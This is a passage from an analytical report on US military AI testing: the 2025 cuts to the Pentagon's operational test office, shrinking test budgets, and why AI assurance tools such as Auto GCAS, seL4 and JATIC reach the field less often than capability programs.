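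On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive. He also ended its contractor support, including the work of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization that managed its test data. Counts of the civilian staff before the order range from 89 to 126. The lowest comes from the data tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), which also show how unevenly the office recovered:

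| Part of the office | Civilian positions, May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Cyber assessment is almost back to its former size, but land warfare has about a quarter of its former positions. The reorganization also closed the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). That directorate would have been a natural choice to write the guidance on testing AI that the National Academies had found missing. It is unclear whether another part of the office took over this work.

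DOT&E had 265 programs on its oversight list in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. Even with the shorter list, each employee had more to do. Based on GAO's figures, there were about three programs per civilian position before the order, nearly six in June 2025 and almost four in January 2026. The list shrank partly for reasons other than the cuts. Some programs had finished testing, merged or been canceled, and DOT&E had decided that others no longer needed oversight.

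Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programs, sometimes in fields they didn't know well, such as electronic warfare. For about two months they had trouble reaching test data because the contract for managing the data had stopped. They also had fewer secure rooms for classified work. They thought these problems made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. GAO reported this increased risk but did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with such a problem.

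DOT&E has even less oversight of programs on the middle tier of acquisition, a pathway that lets the services prototype and field new systems quickly. That speed makes new AI systems obvious candidates for it. In fiscal 2024 DOT&E received $10.6 million to increase its oversight of middle-tier programs, but as of February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110. The pathway is outside the office's formal mandate, and DOT&E staff worried that the services could use it to avoid operational tests.

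### The test budget

The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) shows that the money for operational test and evaluation held steady at first:

| | Fiscal 2025, actual | Fiscal 2026, total | Fiscal 2027, request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test and evaluation | $348.7 million | $336.1 million | $112.4 million |
| All research, development and testing | $143.3 billion | $210.4 billion | $343.7 billion |

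Hegseth's order was supposed to save more than $300 million a year, but Congress gave the operational test and evaluation office nearly as much for fiscal 2026 as it had in 2025. The department then requested a third of the 2026 amount for the office for fiscal 2027, while asking for much more research and development money overall. Under that request, the office would get about 3 cents of every $100 in research and development money, down from 16 cents in fiscal 2026.

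Testing may not fall in proportion to this account. The department may plan to pay for some of the work from other accounts, which can't be determined from the totals alone, and Congress can provide more than the department requests. In the authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress required the secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties, including money for contracts with federally funded research centers. Warren and Norcross argued that the department was not meeting this requirement. The requirement protects the office that judges tests, but it does not oblige programs to use a particular method or meet a particular standard.

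### The department's case and the critics'

Hegseth called much of DOT&E's work redundant and nonessential. He wrote that an internal review had found that this work slowed delivery of the best systems to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025). In a speech that November, he made the argument more broadly: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." By this reasoning, a late weapon also endangers troops, because they have to fight without it.

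This argument is stronger for AI than for most weapons, because engineers may replace a model several times during a year-long test. The National Academies committee also warned that setting requirements for AI as if it were traditional hardware would cause unnecessary delays. GAO acknowledged that the reorganization had streamlined some of DOT&E's processes. Carroll Quade, DOT&E's acting head, wrote in the introduction to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the office had continued its mission of ensuring adequate testing and independent evaluations.

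But the committee wanted to reduce delay by testing continuously, with designers, testers and users working much more closely together, and it wanted the Air Force to spend more on this. Cutting the office that oversees testing speeds up tests only if the office was causing the delay. As of May 2026, the department had not given Congress a required report on how the reorganization had affected testing. Without that report, outsiders can't check Hegseth's claim that the eliminated work was unnecessary.

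The criticism came from both parties. Robert Behler, who led DOT&E during Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could do everything the law required. Republican Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the cuts would in effect reverse congressional policy. Warren and Norcross called them "costly and reckless" and asked whether the department had considered that the services were reducing their own test capabilities. If the services have fewer testers, they are less able to make up for DOT&E's losses.

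GAO found no fielded weapon with a problem that testing had missed because of the cuts, which is the strongest point in the department's favor. But only about a year had passed since the cuts, and a smaller test office is less likely to find and document such a problem.

The public has also lost access to many of the office's past findings, because DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by July 31, 2026. The 2024 report alone ran to 498 pages. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes how lawmakers Warren and Norcross demanded an explanation. They noted that the law requires an unclassified version for Congress whenever a report is classified or controlled. The reports were one of the few regular public sources that might have shown whether a weapon program had used an AI assurance tool in an operational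 test, so the *used* and *fielded* levels are now even harder to verify.

### What the test tools on the market could do

Programs were buying some AI test tools before these changes. The National Academies committee heard from companies that made such tools for the department, including MORSE Corp and CalypsoAI. One developer, working on Project Maven, had built a system that cut the time to evaluate a model from months to hours. The system tested models on data their makers had not seen, so that the models could be compared fairly and improved quickly.

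This is better evidence of practical use than most DARPA tools have. Maven's suppliers had a reason to want the results, since they could improve a model the same day instead of waiting months. The committee did not describe any specific purchase that depended on a score, so its account doesn't quite establish the *used* level. Nor did the committee identify DARPA research as a source of the techniques, which had developed through pilot projects for the department and work for commercial customers.

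Fast evaluation lets a company test many versions of a model, and the best score may be high partly by chance. Suppose a company submits 20 versions, each of which would find 80 percent of vehicles in the long run. On a test with 500 vehicles, chance will typically move each score up or down by nearly 2 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best score will be about 83 percent on average, even though no version is better than the others. Successive versions usually make some of the same errors, which makes the effect smaller, but the buyer should still check the best-scoring version on data for which the company has received no scores.

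The committee found that the tools focused heavily on computer vision and checked a model's accuracy in isolation, but did not yet fully address how the model would affect the complete system. JATIC later had the same limits by design. Some of the companies' techniques were also beginning to appear in or influence government software libraries. MORSE Corp, for example, went on to supply three of JATIC's tools. A company could bring its experience from military pilot projects into the department's shared test software without first going through a DARPA program.

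The committee also looked at commercial software for managing models after deployment. Such products monitor a model's performance, collect new data, retrain the model and send out the new version. Many are designed for a constant, fast connection to a commercial cloud, which a unit near the front may not have. Sending 100 gigabytes of images over a link that carries 2 megabits per second would take more than four and a half days. The unit might have to retrain and test the model itself, with less computing power and fewer specialists.

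The computers on military aircraft also differ in size, power and security requirements, so a supplier may have to adapt its product separately for each type. The committee knew of no off-the-shelf product that met the Air Force's needs for training models across many dispersed sites. It recommended more standardized computing equipment, which would give suppliers a larger market and testers fewer configurations to check.

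The Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center was also paying for new test tools. Its research program, which uses the same 6.3 money as many DARPA projects, had ten technology areas in 2023, including one for testing autonomy and AI. Because the center works with the military's test organizations, its tools start out closer to their likely users than most DARPA tools do. But at the time, only the Air Force Research Laboratory and Edwards Air Force Base represented the Air Force in the working group on autonomy and AI testing, and the committee recommended that more Air Force test organizations join.

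## Why assurance research transitions less readily than capability research

Most of the assurance tools in the earlier cases began far from their potential users. The table lists each program's most successful product and the highest level it has publicly reached.

| Program and product | Kind | Receiving owner | Highest level shown | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI: saliency library | Assurance | CDAO | Maintained | A $2.2 million award for two toolkits |
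| GARD: Armory testbed | Assurance | CDAO | Maintained | An Army contract for the JATIC version |
| JATIC: test suite | Assurance | CDAO | Maintained | Contracts with several developers |
| Assured Autonomy: design and verification tools | Assurance | None named | Released | Public code |
| HACMS: seL4 kernel | Assurance | A foundation outside the department | Released | Public code and proofs; over 20 transitions that officials have not named |
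| Auto GCAS: automatic recovery from dives | Assurance | Air Force F-16 program office | Fielded | More than 600 aircraft equipped, 12 saved |
| SABER: red-team toolkit | Assurance | None yet | None | Work continues |
| Air Combat Evolution: AI pilots behind a safety monitor | Both | A follow-on DARPA program | Used | The Air Force secretary cited its success in his decision on uncrewed jets |
| Maven Smart System | Capability | CDAO | Fielded | Every combatant command uses it |
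| STITCHES: data translation | Capability | Air Force 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing | Fielded, by the Air Force's account | The Air Force's announcement and a yearly budget |
| ALIAS: automated helicopter | Capability | Army research and development command | Maintained | One test helicopter |
| RACER: off-road driving | Capability | None named | None confirmed | Trials with soldiers |

### Is the difference real?

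Ten programs remain after excluding SABER, which is still running, and Air Combat Evolution, which combined both kinds of research. Two of the four capability programs reached the *fielded* level, compared with one of the six assurance programs. This difference could easily be due to chance. If the kind of research made no difference, any three of the ten programs would be equally likely to be the fielded ones, and 40 of the 120 possible sets of three include at least two capability programs. A gap at least this large in favor of capability programs would therefore occur by chance a third of the time.

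Auto GCAS, the one fielded assurance case, is also the least typical. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that it contains no machine learning. It also acts on the aircraft itself, so one could almost call it a capability. Excluding it widens the gap between capability and assurance research, but if fielding were random, both remaining fielded programs would still be capability programs one time in six.

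Larger samples don't settle whether assurance research transitions less readily, because nobody has sorted their projects into assurance and capability. GAO could not calculate a reliable transition rate for DARPA. GAO's *DOD Rapid Innovation Program* (2015) examined a fund that mainly paid small businesses to finish technology the military had said it needed, and found that half of 44 completed projects had transitioned. So even research that starts with a stated military need often fails to transition, and some assurance programs would have stalled whatever they produced.

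Assurance results can also spread without leaving a record. The Potomac Institute found ample evidence of DARPA successes that nobody had counted. It described three usual routes out of the agency: directly into a service's purchasing program, through industry into such a program, or into a service's own research. Assurance tools mostly go to companies and researchers, where outsiders lose track of them. For example, JATIC's *Introduction to HEART* describes HEART as a selection of tools from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which a Linux foundation maintains. A military tester who runs HEART may be relying on an algorithm from a GARD team without knowing it. The Department of Defense's operational test office has a page that lists Armory and the toolbox as available to researchers, so the department's testers could at least have heard of them.

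When methods reach engineers through standards, the source of the research funding is even less visible. According to Military Embedded Systems, John Rushby wrote a guide to formal methods for the Federal Aviation Administration in 1993, and the civil standard for flight software gained a supplement on them in 2012. An engineer can follow that supplement without needing to know who paid for the original research.

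If any of the HACMS transitions put seL4 into a weapon in service without a public report, two of the six assurance programs would have reached the field, rather than one.

Assurance research probably transitions less readily than capability research, but the difference appears later than the usual talk of a valley of death suggests. Four of the six assurance programs have had a paid owner in the department, as have three of the four capability programs. Of those four assurance programs, only Auto GCAS has public evidence of use, while among the capability programs both Maven and STITCHES do. A good explanation therefore has to account for tools that have had an owner but have no known users.

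### Demand without a budget

Program offices buy what their users request and what the rules require. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that Maven's founders searched the military's databases of approved requirements until they found existing requests for help with drone video, then offered their software to meet them. A team with a robustness tool would have found few requests it could meet. Speakers told the National Academies committee that they had difficulty even defining what an AI model should have to pass.

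Senior officials have mostly asked for capability. Stanley (2026) told Congress that the campaign against Iran had changed the question about military AI from "whether it works" to how the department could extend it to more than three million users. GovWin's *A Wartime Approach to AI* lists the seven priority projects in the January 2026 AI strategy, including Swarm Forge and Agent Network. None has testing or assurance in its name, although any of them may include such work.

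User demand alone doesn't get a tool into use. Programs told CDAO that they wanted shared test infrastructure, yet no named program has publicly relied on JATIC. STITCHES had eager users in all the services but nearly disappeared. Auto GCAS moved forward because officials who controlled money pushed for it, even though no rule required it and many pilots had learned to distrust earlier warning systems. Lack of demand therefore explains why assurance research transitions less readily only if "demand" means a request from someone who can pay.

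### The accident that doesn't happen

When a test tool works, the only visible result is that an office rejects a bad model. *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (Rogers, 2002) argued that preventive measures spread slowly, in part because their rewards are delayed. The paper is about preventing addiction, so it supports the idea only by analogy. Still, a program manager who will move to another job in three years has much the same reason to put off paying for prevention.

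Auto GCAS shows both how this can stop a good system and how to overcome it. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the system was working by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the program because of what its accident data seemed to show. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the decision and found that the earlier study "did not have denominators", because it had counted accidents but not flight hours. After adding the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots reacting too late or being incapacitated, rather than from combat or mechanical failure. He estimated that each dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft.

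Mapes was campaigning for the system, so his ratio deserves some caution. But FlightGlobal's *Savings in aircraft losses swing the argument in favour of auto-GCAS* also credits the expected savings with persuading the Pentagon. Advocates can therefore win support for prevention when the harm is frequent and someone has counted it properly. No public record allows a similar calculation for military AI. For Maven, it would require the number of wrong detections, the total number of detections and the cost of acting on the wrong ones.

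However, a forecast of large savings does not always lead to transition. The same laboratory developed a successor, Auto ICAS, which also prevents collisions between aircraft. Edwards Air Force Base cited a Pentagon projection that it would save 18 aircraft, eight pilots and $2.2 billion by 2040 on two types of fighter. The base added that a technical gap was still preventing transition and that closing it would take more development and flight tests. That work still had to be funded. According to AFRL, a national commission on aviation safety had urged the services to adopt requirements that gave human safety greater priority. AFRL still listed Auto ICAS as "near transition".

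### Whether certifiers accept the evidence

An assurance tool is of little use to a company if the official who approves the company's product won't accept the tool's results. Hobbs and colleagues call verification and certification the largest barriers to using autonomous control in safety-critical systems. Auto GCAS mostly avoided these barriers because it was conventional software whose behavior engineers could specify and test in flight.

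The best survey evidence concerns formal methods, the mathematical proofs behind seL4. With Air Force funding, Davis (2013) interviewed 31 people in American aerospace for *Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* and collected 120 comments on barriers to adoption. In four comments, interviewees said that proofs earned no credit toward certification, and in three, that the authorities were reluctant to change. Other problems came up more often, including education (27 comments) and decision makers seeing no advantage over testing (seven). Davis and 11 of the interviewees worked for Rockwell Collins. Only one interviewee came from the Federal Aviation Administration, so certifiers might have ranked the problems differently.

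The civil rules had begun to change by then. HCSS's *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) explains that some objectives in the older flight-software standard specifically called for tests, which made it hard to meet them with a proof. The 2012 supplement removed much of that difficulty. Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report that Airbus and Dassault-Aviation replaced some testing with proofs and found this cost-effective. The savings came largely from maintenance, because engineers could repeat the checks faster after a change. Some of the writers worked for those two companies, but their account of actual use is still better evidence than the increased intent to use formal methods that *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2018) found among professionals in Europe and North America.

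Credit from certifiers thus seems to help in civil aviation, where a company can't sell an airliner without approval, but it didn't lead to wide use of seL4 in the Pentagon. It also can't explain much about JATIC. When an image recognition model only advises an analyst on the ground, the problem is the lack of any certifier, since no airworthiness authority has to approve the model.

### Evidence that expires

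Tools can fall behind the models they were built to test. JATIC's mostly suit image recognition, while the department has turned to generative AI.

This partly explains JATIC's present difficulty but not its slow start, since Maven was using image recognition all along. Some methods also go out of date slowly. The saliency library uses black-box methods, so it can work with model designs newer than the library, as long as the model takes in images and gives scores.

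Test results expire much faster than tools. Suppose an Army office wants to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a driverless truck fails to stop for an obstacle less than once in 1,000 encounters. By the same formula as for the drone-detection software, it needs 2,995 trials without a failure, which takes about five months at 20 trials a day. The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The truck stops every time. With one failure, the office would need about 4,740 trials in total to support the same claim.
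- The trials are independent. A hundred runs at the same parked car on the same morning tell the office much less than a hundred different encounters.
- The trials resemble real use, so a summer test says little about snow.
- The truck's software stays the same throughout.

AFRL's tests of Auto GCAS produced 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Shapiro. Few programs collect this much evidence. If the recoveries are treated as independent, they alone support a failure rate below about 1.8 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, or below 1 in 1,000 with only 81 percent confidence. The engineers could also rely on design analysis and simulation, and the recovery software did not learn.

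If the contractor retrains the truck's neural network, the last assumption no longer holds and the office may have to start again. The National Academies committee wrote that a retrained model needs regression testing, which checks whether a change has broken something that used to work.

The office could try to carry over part of the old evidence by counting each earlier trial as a fraction w of a new one. After an update, a perfect record of 2,995 trials would count as 2,995w new trials, and the office would need 2,995 × (1 − w) more. It would apply the same discount at every later update.

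| Value of old evidence after an update | New trials per update | Days at 20 trials a day | Trials for monthly updates over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,995 | 150 | 35,940 |
| Half | 1,498 | 75 | 17,976 |
| 80 percent | 599 | 30 | 7,188 |
| 95 percent | 150 | 8 | 1,800 |

Monthly updates become practical only if about 80 percent of the evidence still applies after each update. To assume that it does, the office would need a reason to think the new network behaves like the old one, and the committee noted that theory gives little guidance on the behavior of many AI models when their input is noisy or corrupted.

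Some jobs, such as detecting obstacles, take less work to retest. If the office recorded what the truck's cameras saw, it could run the new network on all 2,995 recordings in an afternoon and check whether it still detects each obstacle. This works only if the contractor didn't train the new network on those recordings. It doesn't work as well for steering, because a different steering command changes what the cameras see next.

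A run-time monitor like the X-62A's avoids much of the problem, because evidence about the monitor can remain fully valid when the network changes. Engineers are still extending the approach. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes putting a newer type of monitor on the same test jet, whereas earlier work had used a simulation.

Test results that go out of date are a bigger problem for slow methods of assurance than for assurance in general. The cost of repeating tests gives a fast-moving program a strong reason to avoid them, but it should also make tools that automate testing more attractive, as it did for Maven's suppliers.

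### Upkeep and commercial substitutes

After a research contract ends, software that no one is paid to maintain soon becomes incompatible with the systems around it. Armory avoided this because it already had an Army contract when DARPA's funding ran out. Assured Autonomy's tools had no follow-on contract on the public record, and lack of maintenance may be the main reason they went no further.

Lack of funding explains less about the tools that did receive money. After two or three years of funded maintenance, there is no public example of a program decision that used them. That may be too short a time to judge, since Auto GCAS took nearly thirty years to reach the fleet.

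Commercial tools may also have taken the place of DARPA's, since a program office with access to commercial testing services might never look at a free research tool. In 2021 the JAIC asked companies to bid for AI testing services under agreements with a ceiling of more than $249 million, according to Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). That ceiling is over 100 times Kitware's later $2.2 million award, although the department could spend less than the ceiling.

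If military programs chose commercial test products over DARPA's tools, then assurance would have reached the field even though those tools stalled, which would be much less worrying. There is little evidence for or against this, and no program has publicly said it chose a commercial product over Armory or the saliency library. Commercial products and DARPA's tools are also hard to separate, because companies maintain both of those tools.

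### Methods that weren't ready

Some products, such as GARD's defenses, did not work well enough. But seL4 and the early version of Auto GCAS both worked, and their adoption was still delayed. Results from the Rapid Innovation Program also suggest that technical weakness is only part of the explanation. GAO reported that 85 percent of the projects funded in fiscal 2011 were likely to meet most of their technical goals, but only 50 percent had a commitment of future funding from a military user. So roughly a third of the projects were on course technically but had no such commitment. The program's projects started with fairly mature technology, so technical failure is probably more common at DARPA.

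Capability programs also get more room for error. Reilly (2021), in *STITCHES transition to 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing*, reports that Colonel William Young, who commanded the wing that took over STITCHES, praised having people who could accept imperfect software and turn it into something useful. An imperfect detector can still save an analyst time, but an imperfect proof of safety may be worse than none if it makes an officer overconfident. This problem applies mainly to tools meant to provide a guarantee, since a tool that looks for faults can be useful even if it misses most of them, as VerifAI was with Boeing's taxiing system.

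### How Auto GCAS and STITCHES got through

Auto GCAS and STITCHES are the best tests of the explanations. Auto GCAS reached the field even though it is an assurance method whose success is invisible. STITCHES is a capability, but it nearly failed for reasons that usually stop assurance tools.

Auto GCAS had a sponsor well above the F-16 program. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* describes a 2005 goal of cutting ground-collision accidents by 75 percent and a Pentagon safety council, with nine task forces, that was to achieve it. A Department of Defense budget document describes central funding for promising aviation safety technology in support of the defense secretary's 75 percent target. The same document reports 29 aviation accidents of the most serious kind in fiscal 2009, which destroyed 18 aircraft and killed 28 people. The department could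 use such figures to measure progress every year.

The system was also easy to add. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that AFRL handed its work to three fighter program offices in 2010 and that the version for newer F-16s was "purely a software update". Older F-16s had to wait because they had analog flight computers and needed new processor cards. The F-22 office kept the recovery maneuver but replaced the terrain map with a preset altitude. Each office could decide what suited its aircraft and would benefit directly from losing fewer of them. Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Adding Auto GCAS To T-7As* reports that the Air Force will also put the system on its new training jet.

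The long delay also had a technical cause. NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)* notes that data storage was at first too limited to put the system on operational aircraft. Better accident statistics in 1990 therefore might not have got the system into the fleet much sooner.

STITCHES was technically ready before anyone knew how to pay for it. "We are getting tremendous pull and demand for it," Tim Grayson, the head of DARPA's Strategic Technology Office, said in FedScoop's *DARPA program that could enable JADC2 at risk*. But the software did not fit into either the research budget or the sustainment budget. No single program office was responsible for it, because it connected systems that belonged to different offices, and no military unit had the job of using it. DARPA's money was due to run out the next spring, after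 which the code would remain available inside the department but the team that understood it would break up. An assurance tool could have been in the same position.

The Air Force's new 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing took over STITCHES in 2021. Reilly reports that officials set up a dedicated team to run a help desk and solve other organizations' problems with the tool. Young thought they might have found "a way to cheat the valley of death". HigherGov's *Electronic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming (EWIR)* shows a budget line that started at $15 million in fiscal 2022 and fell to $10.4 million in 2024, with $17.1 million requested for 2025. Some of the money was for testing STITCHES. In September 2025 the wing signed a further agreement worth up to $17.7 million, according to Federal Compass' *Air Force Award FA87502590003*, though it had committed only $25,000 at that point.

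Deloitte describes the tool's first operational use, based on June 2022 interviews with Young and the team's leader. The tool linked a radio, a radar warning receiver and an air-launched munition so that the munition could receive new target information in flight. The Air Force put it "straight into the field" instead of through the usual lengthy tests. This account further supports the *fielded* level, although it comes from the people responsible for the tool. The case also shows how the military can field an urgently needed capability before establishing that it is safe.

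Both programs ended up with an owner whose own mission benefited. The F-16 office would lose fewer jets, and the wing could connect systems that it needed to work together. With JATIC, by contrast, CDAO pays for the tools, a weapon program has to spend time running them, and much of the benefit goes to troops who may never hear of the test. The program manager who runs the tool may get only bad news and a delay. This split between those who pay, those who do the work and those who benefit fits the stalled cases better than any single explanation above. It would also explain why it is easier to find owners for assurance tools than users. With so few cases, this remains a hypothesis, but future programs could test it.

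### Remedies

Contracts could require assurance. Davis collected 76 suggestions for overcoming the barriers to formal methods, including four to require formal methods in new contracts, and concluded that a decision by senior leaders could remove most of the barriers. HACMS supports this conclusion, because its contractors had the skills but no customer who demanded proofs. Auto GCAS suggests that officials should require a result rather than a tool. Its target of 75 percent fewer accidents left engineers free to find the best method and could not be met with paperwork alone.

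A badly written requirement can do harm, however. The National Academies committee warned that officials might discard an AI system for missing a narrow specification even though it did better than expected. A limit on a system's failure rate, with a stated confidence level, would be less likely to cause this than a list of approved software.

A second remedy is to give assurance tools an owner with its own budget. The Mitchell Institute's *Speed Is Life* (2021) recommended that the Air Force make each of its software tools for connecting systems a program of record, with specially trained officers in the units to operate them. STITCHES is good evidence for combining steady funding with people whose job is to use the tool, and JATIC is a warning against providing only the funding. A separate program of record would be excessive for a tool as small as the saliency library. A single budget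 line for the whole suite would be more practical and would let outsiders see whether the department was still paying for it.

The owner also has to be easy to find. Vincent reported that the website of CDAO's successor listed only two officials in November 2026. A program manager outside the office who wanted help with JATIC would not know from that list whom to ask.

DARPA and the services could also develop a capability and its assurance together. Air Combat Evolution is the best example, because the AI pilots could fly only because of its safety monitor. Assured Autonomy also paired its tools with real vehicles, and the Army, Boeing and Northrop Grumman took part, but those partners could carry on without the tools after the demonstrations. Joint work therefore seems to help most when the capability can't go ahead without the assurance. DARPA's four formal methods projects with the services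 should provide better evidence by 2028, particularly if the Air Force applies the results to the software its Reaper crews use.

Joint programs carry their own risk, because a team that wants its aircraft to fly has a reason to accept weak evidence that the aircraft is safe. The X-62A's monitor was older than the AI pilots and had a separate track record. If the same contractor built both the AI and a new monitor, someone else would need to check the monitor, which is harder to arrange now that the operational test office has lost half its civilian positions.

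Better records may be the cheapest remedy. Mapes revived Auto GCAS using accident reports and flight-hour data that the Air Force already had. CDAO could ask programs to log each serious AI error and how many times the system was used, even if the results stayed secret. An office could then estimate what a test tool would have saved, and there would be no case for funding a tool that would have saved nothing.
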